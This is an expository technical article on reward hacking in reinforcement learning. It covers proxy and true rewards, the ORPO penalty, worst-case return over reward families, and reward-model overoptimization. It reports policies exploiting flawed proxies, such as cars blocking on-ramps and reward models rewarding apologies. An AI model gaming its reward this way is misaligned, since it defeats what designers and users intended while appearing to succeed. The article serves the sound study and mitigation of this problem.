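# Worst-case and average return as measures of policies trained on imperfect rewards

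## Returns, proxy rewards and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. For most practical tasks, nobody can write a rule that rewards exactly what the designers want, so they train the program on an approximation. The program can then score very well on the approximation but do badly at the intended task, which means a high training score does not show that it does what the designers wanted.

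### Policies, returns and occupancy

At each time step the environment is in some *state*, for instance the position and speed of every car on a stretch of road. The program chooses an *action*, such as braking one of the cars. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The program follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to every *state-action pair*, which is a state $s$ together with an action $a$ available in that state. This set-up is called a Markov decision process.

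Rewards arrive over many steps, and the usual convention gives later ones less weight. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. A single run through the environment is a *trajectory*, and its discounted rewards add up to the return of that trajectory. Chance enters both the policy and the environment, so two runs of one policy rarely give the same sum. The *return* of the policy is the expected value over all the trajectories it might produce. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it with one extra factor:

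$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(1-\gamma)\,(R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots)\big]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expected value over the trajectories of policy $\pi$. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ makes them add up to one. A policy that earns a reward of 5 at every step has a return of 5, whatever the discount factor.

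The same weights describe where a policy spends its time. The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in the pair $(s,a)$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy always visits some pair at the first step and never again, that pair's occupancy is 0.1. The shares over all pairs sum to one, and they give a second expression for the return:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

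Return is therefore the average reward over the pairs a policy visits, weighted by how much time it spends in each. This makes return linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the return, and the return under a sum of two reward functions is the sum of the two returns. Adding a constant to every reward adds that constant to every policy's return, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. The formula depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ and on the goal only through $R$, so once someone has $\mu_\pi$, they can compute the policy's return under any reward function without running the policy again.

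### The proxy and the true reward

The *true reward* is the reward function that expresses what the designers want, and the *proxy reward* is the one they train on. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars regulate the flow among a larger number of human drivers. The designers want short journeys, so the true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles. A designer might train on average speed instead. When people drive normally, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes, so speed seems like a reasonable proxy.

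Training on average speed as a proxy reward produced autonomous cars that blocked highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway moved freely, which raised average speed, but the cars on the ramp stood still and their commute times grew without limit. In the same experiments, a policy based on a common model of human driving had a true return of about −2,280, while policies trained on the proxy without constraints had a median true return of about −57,380 over five training runs.

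The traffic simulator is one of five test environments used repeatedly in this literature. In each, the experimenters designate a true reward, which they withhold from training and use for scoring. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use the same five in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Commute time, with smaller terms for driving style | Average speed in place of commute time |
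| Pandemic | Infections, level of restrictions, abruptness of changes, political cost | The same without political cost |
| Glucose | Health of a simulated diabetes patient | Monetary cost of treatment |
| Chatbot training | Score from a large reward model | Score from a small reward model |
| Tomato watering | Number of plants watered | The same, plus a reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all plants look watered |

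The chatbot row differs somewhat from the others because the large reward model is itself an approximation. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on the large one to set an upper limit, because they found that a policy could exploit it too with enough optimization.

### What makes a reward a proxy, and when a policy has hacked it

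Some condition has to separate a proxy from an arbitrary reward function. Training on the true reward with its sign reversed would produce terrible results, but few people would call that a failure of a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy with some distribution of behaviour in mind, and that the proxy tracks the true reward under that distribution. They make this precise with a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (their term is "base policy"), such as the model of human driving in the traffic simulator or the language model before reinforcement learning in chatbot training.

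The *correlation level* $r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$, taken over the pairs that the reference policy visits and weighted by its occupancy:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right]$$

Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero. This condition covers both learned and hand-written rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most $\epsilon$ times the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. For example, an error of a tenth of the variance guarantees a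 correlation of at least 0.9.

*Reward hacking* then has a definite threshold. It occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

An invented example with three situations on the road shows how a respectable correlation and a severe failure can go together.

| Situation | Reference policy's share of time | Proxy reward | True reward |
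|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Free flow | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Blocked ramp | 0.02 | 2 | −2 |

The correlation is 0.53. The reference policy has a proxy return of 0.52 and a true return of 0.44. A policy that always blocks the ramp has a proxy return of 2 and a true return of −2. The correlation is still positive because the reference policy rarely blocks the ramp, so the disagreement there has little effect on it.

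The correlation limits how bad the true reward can be unless the reference policy's share is exactly zero. If the true reward of a blocked ramp were −20, for example, the correlation would drop to −0.23 and speed would no longer qualify as a proxy. Earlier work on robust decision-making assumed that proxy and true reward differ by at most some constant in every state-action pair. Laidlaw and colleagues reject that assumption as unrealistic, and the example of cars waiting indefinitely on a ramp supports their view.

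An older definition does not require a reference policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if some policy has a higher return than another under one function and a lower return under the other. Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy but lower under the true reward, so the two reward functions are hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

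Almost every usable proxy is hackable under this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof relies on the linearity of return. Hackability is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular policy has gone wrong.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the older definition to a set that contains only the trained policy and the reference policy. If the trained policy has the higher proxy return, the proxy is hackable over this set exactly when the trained policy has the lower true return. This is the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues, so the two definitions agree in this case.

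Many writers use "reward hacking" more loosely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) applies it to any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, including exploiting bugs in a simulator. Under the threshold definition, a policy that exploits a bug has not hacked the reward if it still beats the reference policy on true return. A policy can also fall below the threshold without doing anything that looks like a trick.

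The reference policy determines both which rewards count as proxies and how low a true return must be to count as hacking. If the reference policy is poor, a mediocre return may not count. Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in the five environments. In each, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, and training on the proxy without restraint led to a true return below the reference policy's. This is good evidence that the definition fits familiar failures, but it can't be used to estimate how often proxies fail, because these environments were already known as examples of reward hacking.

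### Normalization and distance from the reference policy

Speed and commute time have different units, so their raw returns are not comparable. To compare them, we *normalize* each reward by subtracting its mean under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation under that policy. Suppose the reference policy is in pair A 80% of the time and pair B 20% of the time, and the proxy reward is 10 in A and 20 in B. The proxy's mean is 12 and its standard deviation is 4, so the normalized rewards are −0.5 in A and 2 in B. A trained policy that is in A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time has a raw return of 16 and a normalized return of 1.

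After normalization, the reference policy always has a return of zero, and a return of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation. Reward hacking becomes a negative return under the normalized true reward. Because return is linear, normalization never changes which of two policies scores higher under a given reward. Liu and colleagues fix the same mean and standard deviation for every candidate true reward, so that returns under different candidates share a scale.

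The trained policy in this example has also moved away from the reference policy. The *occupancy ratio* $L$ measures this move for each pair as the trained policy's occupancy divided by the reference policy's.

| Pair | Reference policy | Trained policy | Occupancy ratio $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

The mean of $L$ under the reference policy is always 1, here $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 3$. A single measure of distance therefore has to look at how widely $L$ spreads around 1. The *chi-squared divergence* is the mean of $L^2$ under the reference policy, minus one:

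$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[L^2] - 1 = 0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 9 - 1 = 1$$

Two policies with the same occupancy measure have a divergence of zero. The divergence also equals the average of $L - 1$ under the trained policy's occupancy measure, which both research groups estimate from sampled trajectories.

Squaring makes the measure very sensitive to pairs that the reference policy seldom visits. The ramp-blocking policy from the earlier example spends all its time where the reference policy spends 2%, so its ratio there is 50 and its divergence is 49. If a policy visits a pair that the reference policy never visits, the ratio's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. These *unseen pairs* are also the ones where the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward. ORPO, the training method of Laidlaw and colleagues, penalizes the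 square root of this divergence, and a related penalty appears in the worst-case formula that Liu and colleagues derive.

### Two meanings of "average"

Return is an average over the trajectories that a policy might produce, calculated with a single reward function. In practice, researchers estimate it by running the policy many times and taking the mean, which a paper may report as the "average return".

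When the true reward is unknown, one can also average a policy's return over all the reward functions that might be the true one. This set of functions is a *reward family*, and the average is the *family-average return*. Liu and colleagues compute one by drawing 1,000 reward functions at a given correlation level and reporting the mean and variance of each policy's return over the draws. This second average is over uncertainty about what the designers want, whereas the first is over chance events on the road.

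The *worst-case return* is a policy's lowest return across all rewards in the family, where each return is an average over trajectories. A policy with a good worst-case return can therefore have some disastrous trajectories, as long as its other trajectories make up for them under every reward in the family.

When the true reward is unknown, average and worst-case return can rank two trained policies differently. Suppose a designer considers two normalized reward functions equally plausible. The first policy has a return of 3 under the first reward function and −1 under the second, while the second policy has returns of 0.8 and 0.4. The first policy has the higher average return (1 against 0.6), but the second has the higher worst-case return (0.4 against −1). If the second reward function is the true one, the first policy is worse than the reference policy it was meant to improve on. If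 the first is true, choosing the second policy gives up most of the available gain.

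## Scoring by return under one reward

The simplest way to score a trained policy is to run it many times and compute its return under one reward function. If that function is the true reward, the score measures what the designers want. Experiments on reward hacking usually use this score, and it has advantages over the alternatives.

### The case for true return

Scoring a policy by its true return requires no assumption about which other rewards the designers might have meant. Worst-case and family-average returns depend on a reward family, so two researchers who choose different families can score the same policy differently. With a known true reward, their scores would differ only by sampling error. The true reward is also defined for every state-action pair, including unseen ones.

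The standard error of an average return over $n$ runs is the standard deviation of the runs' returns divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If 25 runs have a standard deviation of 100, the standard error is 20, and halving it takes 100 runs. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, averaged 5 runs per policy in a traffic simulator and 32 in a pandemic simulator when they built a benchmark for detecting reward hacking. Training also adds variation, because the same method can produce different policies from different random seeds. Researchers handle this by training several policies and reporting the spread of their returns.

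Benchmark designers can compute this score because they know the true reward, which they withhold from training. A method can't adapt to a reward it never receives, so a high true return is good evidence that the method worked despite a flawed proxy, at least in that environment.

### What proxy training did to true return

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the experiments that later work builds on, in the five environments described above. Each environment needed a reference policy. For traffic, they trained a network to imitate a standard model of human driving. The pandemic policy imitated a mix of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used during COVID-19, and the glucose policy imitated a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. The chatbot's reference policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers. For tomato watering, they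 trained a policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, to leave room for improvement.

They trained policies on the proxy with and without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, using five random seeds for each setting. The table gives median true returns. Its ORPO column is for the version that penalizes chi-squared divergence between state-action occupancies.

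| Environment and flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: speed replaces commute time | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic: political cost missing | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose: treatment cost replaces health | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot: small reward model replaces large one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
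| Tomato watering: extra reward at the sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The policies trained without a penalty are the cases of reward hacking described earlier. ORPO beat the reference policy in all five environments, but by very different amounts. If the return from training on the true reward is a rough upper limit, ORPO closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and that limit in the traffic and glucose environments, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulator.

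In tomato watering, ORPO achieved a higher return than the policy trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward doesn't always find the best policy. The test also favored ORPO because the reference policy had learned from the true reward, and a penalty that keeps a new policy close to the reference passes on some of what it learned.

Medians can hide failed training runs. In the traffic simulator, training with an alternative penalty based on how often a policy visits each state gave a respectable median true return of −1,340, but the standard deviation across seeds was 22,600. Since returns there are negative, at least one of the five runs must have ended far below the median. ORPO's standard deviation in the same simulator was 50.

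### The ORPO objective

ORPO looks for the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The first term is the proxy return, and the second penalizes moving away from the reference policy. The penalty strength $\lambda$ shrinks as the correlation level $r$ rises, because optimizing a better proxy requires less restraint.

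The formula comes from a lower bound on true return. Let $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ be the normalized proxy and true rewards, and consider the difference $D = \tilde Z - rZ$. Under the reference policy, $D$ has a mean of zero and a variance of $1 - r^2$. The trained policy's mean of $D$ equals the reference policy's mean of $(L-1)D$, where $L$ is the occupancy ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that mean can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Rearranging gives

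$$J(\pi, Z) \ge \frac{1}{r}\left( J(\pi, \tilde Z) - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})} \right)$$

If the right-hand side is above zero, the policy has a higher true return than the reference policy. The bound holds only for policies with no unseen pairs, and the right-hand side may not be above zero for any policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where this happens even though a better policy exists.

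The penalty changes how policies rank in the earlier three-situation road example, where $\lambda$ is 0.46. A policy that always blocks the ramp has a proxy return of 2, but the square root of its divergence is 7, so its penalized score is about −1.2. The reference policy has no penalty and scores 0.52, so it now ranks higher. A policy that always keeps traffic in free flow also scores 0.52 after its penalty, although its true return is much higher than the reference policy's (1 against 0.44).

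In practice, a second network learns to tell the two policies' state-action pairs apart, and its output gives an estimate of $L$. The algorithm subtracts an amount proportional to $L$ from the proxy reward for each pair, updates the policy on the reduced reward, and repeats.

Chatbot training already uses a related penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it grows slowly for very unusual behaviour. A penalty on actions can also miss the effect of small changes that build up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Training with the action-based KL penalty in the same simulator produced a median true return of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's. For chatbots,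 penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, because training treats each prompt and answer as a single step.

### Tuning on a reward that nobody has

The formula for $\lambda$ requires $r$, which depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the best true return. Outside the chatbot environment, they tried seven strengths for chi-squared penalties, from $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ down to $0.01\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$. The best strength for ORPO was $0.2\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ in traffic, glucose and tomato watering, and $0.02\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ in the pandemic simulator. The formula would give those values only if the correlations were about 0.98 and 0.9998, respectively. The search therefore probably chose weaker penalties than the theory recommends, and the guarantee covers those penalties only if the correlations were that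 high.

True return depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. In traffic, a strength of $0.05\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$ gave a median true return of −54,350, almost as bad as no penalty. Quadrupling the strength raised the median to the −1,150 in the table. In glucose, the best strength gave about −47,500, while the strongest gave −113,300, well below the reference policy. A strong penalty should hold a policy close to the reference, so errors in estimating the divergence or in optimizing the policy probably explain that last result.

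A designer with a real task can't run this search. Liu and colleagues also call the selection "infeasible in practice" and choose their own setting by worst-case return instead. The designer could ask people to score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and estimate $r$ from their scores. But for any weakly correlated proxy, the formula would then give a strength near $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, the setting that failed in the glucose task.

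Searching on true return also inflates the reported result a little, because the best of several noisy medians tends to overstate what a new set of training runs would achieve. This bias doesn't explain ORPO's lead over KL penalties outside the chatbot environment, since the KL penalty results there were selected from 13 or 14 strengths.

### Rising proxy return, falling true return

Pan and colleagues show why a designer who lacks the true reward gets little warning from watching proxy return. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others measured a different quantity, and one measured the right kind of quantity over too small an area. They then enlarged the policy network by two to four orders of magnitude.

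True return dropped for five of the nine proxies, often while proxy return kept rising. In four of those cases the drop was sudden. With average speed as the proxy, small networks merged a car onto the highway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp instead, so results from small networks did not indicate what larger ones would do.

Flawed proxies don't always cause harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them more points.

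Most of the proxies that Pan and colleagues examined correlated positively with the true reward, but true return could still fall, as in the road example. The exception was speed as a proxy for commute time, for which they measured a negative correlation over runs of their own policies. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation under their model of human driving. The two groups may have calculated it differently, but the contrast fits the general point that correlation depends on whose behaviour supplies the data.

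Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They tested several such detectors on five tasks. Random guessing would rate a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 50% of the time, and every detector did so less than 60% of the time on at least one task. Distance from a trusted policy can usefully restrain training, but these results give little reason to use it in place of a score.

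### One true reward among many

A benchmark's true reward is also only one of the rewards that designers might have meant. For example, two research groups gave the glucose simulator's rewards opposite roles. Laidlaw and colleagues treat patient health as the true reward and monetary cost as the proxy. Pan and colleagues take the view of a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, so they treat cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. They price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall.

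Pan and colleagues count that outcome as a failure, but the same fall in risk would count as a success if health were the true reward. Both groups have a defensible goal, and the score depends on whose goal the experimenters chose as the true reward.

The choice of weights raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Liu and colleagues report that the true reward in the pandemic simulator gives infections and political cost a weight of 10 each, the level of restrictions 0.1, and smooth changes 0.01. A health ministry could reasonably want political cost to count for half as much, and that might change the ranking of two policies. More runs wouldn't show which ranking to use, because the standard error measures random variation between runs, not the effect of choosing a different reward.

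A single score can also omit something that matters. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose task success rises while a specific kind of failure becomes more common, so scoring them by task success alone would show only improvement. The simulator measures both the success and the failure independently of the training reward.

### Larger reward models as stand-ins

For chatbots, even a benchmark designer can't write down the true reward, because it depends on what people would think of each answer. Asking people about every answer from every trained policy costs too much, so researchers use a large reward model in place of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use one with 8 billion parameters, and their proxy has 70 million.

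Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this approach standard in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained smaller proxy models on preferences from a large "gold" model. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, its gold score rose and then fell. The curves changed smoothly with proxy size, so they could predict the peak gold score for a given size.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise at a larger scale. A 70-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, up to 300,000 pairs in all, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

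$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The reason for the cap is that the proxy has information only about answers that appear in the comparisons, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the cap by only about 40%. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization brings no more gain and may reduce the gold score.

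This formula fits the measured curves closely, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. But it describes how a small model's scores diverge from those of a large gold model, which these experiments define as correct. The fit doesn't show whether people would agree with the gold model's scores.

There is good reason to doubt that they always would, because a reward model learns from a limited set of human choices and can pick up features that merely accompany good answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is, $s$ is an irrelevant feature and $\alpha$ is the weight on acceptability.

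Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6. An answer with $q = 0.8$ and none of the irrelevant feature ($s = 0$) gets 0.48, while an answer with $q = 0.3$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.58. A policy trained on this reward will prefer the worse answer. A larger model may have a higher $\alpha$, but the same problem arises whenever $\alpha$ is below 1 and optimization is strong enough. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model was exploitable too, which is consistent with this.

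They also checked their chatbot results with a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, which compared each trained policy's answers with the reference policy's. The chi-squared policies won between 52% and 54% of comparisons across five seeds. The KL policies had a similar median, but one won only 12%. These results support the claim that the chi-squared penalty is more reliable. They also suggest that the rise in reward-model score from 16.37 to 16.94 reflected a small improvement in the answers.

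More recent work often uses a large general-purpose model as the judge and keeps it out of training. The judge in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a 235-billion-parameter model that scores answers only at evaluation time. This prevents a policy from learning the judge's weaknesses directly, but it gives less protection if the judge and the training reward share a weakness, because a policy that exploits that weakness will inflate both scores.

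Direct comparisons of judge models with people are encouraging but limited. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), labels averaged over two judge models matched human labels on 92% of audited examples. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, found that most of the models it tested identified hacking well on unambiguous problems, but its data contained only 12 examples of hacking, too few to distinguish between the best judges.

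A reward model that is highly accurate on a fixed set of examples may be less accurate on the answers of a policy trained to score well on it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general treatment of the field, therefore recommends testing the final system with fresh human judgments and adversarial prompts, however high its reward-model score.

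## Scoring by the worst return over a family of rewards

Suppose a designer trains a policy on average speed and knows only that the true reward correlates with this proxy at some level $r$ when people drive normally. Many reward functions fit that description, and a policy might do well under most of them and terribly under a few. Any of them could be the true reward, so the designer can guarantee only the policy's lowest return across them.

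Liu and colleagues base both a score and a training method on this argument. The worst case is attractive partly because it doesn't require judging which candidate rewards are more likely, as an average does. It also suits anyone who already has an acceptable way of operating and mainly wants to avoid making things worse. For example, a traffic authority could adopt a new policy with some confidence if the policy beat ordinary driving under every reward the authority might have meant.

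### The candidates for the true reward

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues describe the set of rewards as the space of all "r-correlated proxy rewards". The wording can mislead, because there is only one proxy and the designer knows it. The members of the set are candidates for the true reward. (Correlation is symmetric, so the proxy also has correlation $r$ with each of them, which may explain the name.)

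Let $\tilde Z$ be the normalized proxy. A reward function $Z$ belongs to the family if it meets three conditions under the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[Z] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[Z^2] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[Z \tilde Z] = r$$

The first two conditions fix the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, and the third sets the correlation. Nobody knows the true reward's mean or standard deviation, but fixing them, like normalization, doesn't change how policies rank. The ranking would stay the same even if the standard deviation $V$, which multiplies every improvement over the reference policy, could lie anywhere in some range. A policy with a positive score would have its worst case at the smallest $V$, and a policy with a negative score at the largest, so a higher score would still mean a better worst case.

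The score depends mainly on the correlation condition and changes greatly with the value of $r$. The derivation below takes both the family and $r$ as given.

### Deriving the worst return

The family usually contains infinitely many rewards, so nobody can find the lowest return by checking each one. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the lowest return, and why it holds is easiest to see geometrically.

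We can treat each reward function as a vector with one coordinate for every state-action pair that the reference policy visits. We define the inner product of two vectors as the mean, under the reference policy, of the product of the two reward functions. If the functions have mean zero, the length of a vector is the standard deviation of its function, and two vectors are at right angles when their functions are uncorrelated.

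The proxy $\tilde Z$ and every candidate $Z$ have length 1, and the correlation $r$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Each candidate therefore splits into a part along the proxy and a residual:

$$Z = r\tilde Z + E$$

The residual $E$ has mean zero, is uncorrelated with the proxy, and has length $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. All candidates share the term $r\tilde Z$ and differ only in the direction of $E$, so the family is a sphere centred on $r\tilde Z$.

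The policy splits in the same way. Its occupancy ratio $L$ is 1 wherever it spends as much time as the reference policy, so $L - 1$ records its departure from the reference, and the squared length of $L-1$ is the chi-squared divergence. Let $p$ be the policy's normalized proxy return. Then

$$L - 1 = p\,\tilde Z + G$$

where $G$ is the part of the departure that has no correlation with the proxy. By Pythagoras, the length of $G$ is

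$$s = \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - p^2}$$

The return under a candidate $Z$ is the mean of $LZ$ under the reference policy. Since $Z$ has mean zero, this equals the mean of $(L-1)Z$. Multiplying out the two splits leaves only two terms, because the parts along the proxy are at right angles to the residuals:

$$J(\pi, Z) = r p + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[G E]$$

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second depends on the direction of $E$, and it is lowest when $E$ points exactly opposite to $G$. It then equals minus the product of the two lengths, which gives the formula:

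$$\text{worst-case return} = r p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\; s$$

Every candidate reward assigns $r$ per unit of movement in the proxy's direction. The candidates differ in how they score movement perpendicular to that direction, and the worst candidate penalizes whatever perpendicular movement the policy made.

Liu and colleagues first obtain this result with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for optimizing under constraints. Alone, this method only finds points where small changes make no difference, and these need not be minima here because the fixed standard deviation makes the family non-convex. They therefore add the geometric argument that a linear function on a sphere has only two such points, its maximum and its minimum, so the solution they found must give the lowest return.

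### Two policies with the same proxy return

In an invented example of the formula, the reference policy spends a quarter of its time in each of four state-action pairs, and the correlation level is 0.6. Policy A splits its time evenly between the first two pairs, while policy B spends all of its time in the first.

| Pair | Reference policy | Normalized proxy | Policy A | Policy B | Worst reward for B |
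|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

Both policies have a proxy return of $p = 1$, the highest possible, so the proxy can't separate them.

Policy A's occupancy ratios are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Subtracting 1 from each gives $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which equals the proxy. The sideways part is therefore zero ($s = 0$), so A's return is $0.6 \times 1 = 0.60$ under every reward in the family, and its worst-case return is also 0.60.

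Policy B's occupancy ratios are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so its departure is $(3, -1, -1, -1)$. Removing the proxy's part leaves $G = (2, -2, 0, 0)$. The mean square of $G$ is 2, so $s$ is about 1.41. The square root of $1 - 0.6^2$ is 0.8, so B's worst-case return is $0.6 - 0.8 \times 1.41 = -0.53$.

The last column shows the reward that produces this result. It comes from adding a residual of length 0.8, pointing opposite to $G$, to 0.6 times the proxy. It satisfies all three conditions:

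- **Mean:** $(-0.53 + 1.73 - 0.60 - 0.60)/4 = 0$.
- **Variance:** $(0.28 + 3.00 + 0.36 + 0.36)/4 = 1$.
- **Correlation with the proxy:** $(-0.53 + 1.73 + 0.60 + 0.60)/4 = 0.6$.

Policy B has a return of −0.53 under a reward that is consistent with everything the designer knows. Swapping that reward's first two values produces another member of the family, under which B has a return of 1.73. The proxy gives pairs 1 and 2 the same reward, but the true reward may differ between them. Policy B relies entirely on pair 1, unlike A, so its return is sensitive to that difference.

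The three-situation road example from earlier has only three pairs, so there is just one sideways direction and the family has exactly two members. One of them is the true reward. The policy that always blocks the ramp gets its worst normalized return, −4.03, under that reward, so the worst-case score correctly identifies the policy as disastrous.

The policy that keeps traffic in free flow has a normalized return of 0.93 under the true reward, but its worst-case return is only 0.01. The worst case comes from the family's other member, which gives a blocked ramp a reward of about 6.9. No traffic planner would take that reward function seriously, yet it meets all three conditions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call "over-conservatism", and offer a narrower family as one remedy.

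### A guaranteed improvement over the reference policy

The reference policy has a proxy return of $p = 0$ and doesn't depart from itself, so $s = 0$ and its worst-case return is 0 for any $r$. A policy with a positive score therefore beats the reference policy under every candidate reward by at least that score.

Liu and colleagues state this as their Theorem 1. If the true reward $R$ belongs to the family and the policy has no unseen pairs, then

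$$J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \;\ge\; r p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\; s$$

The inequality holds because the true reward is one of the candidates, and the return under it can't be lower than the minimum over all of them. If the true reward's standard deviation under the reference policy isn't 1, the right-hand side must be multiplied by that standard deviation. For example, if the true reward were measured in minutes of delay avoided and had a standard deviation of 5 minutes, policy A's score of 0.60 would guarantee an average improvement of 3 minutes.

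When a policy's proxy return is at least the reference policy's, the guarantee increases with $r$. Underestimating $r$ therefore makes the guarantee smaller than necessary but still valid, while overestimating it can guarantee an improvement that does not occur.

Rearranging the formula gives a simple test. A policy with a positive $p$ is sure to beat the reference policy when

$$\frac{s}{p} < \frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

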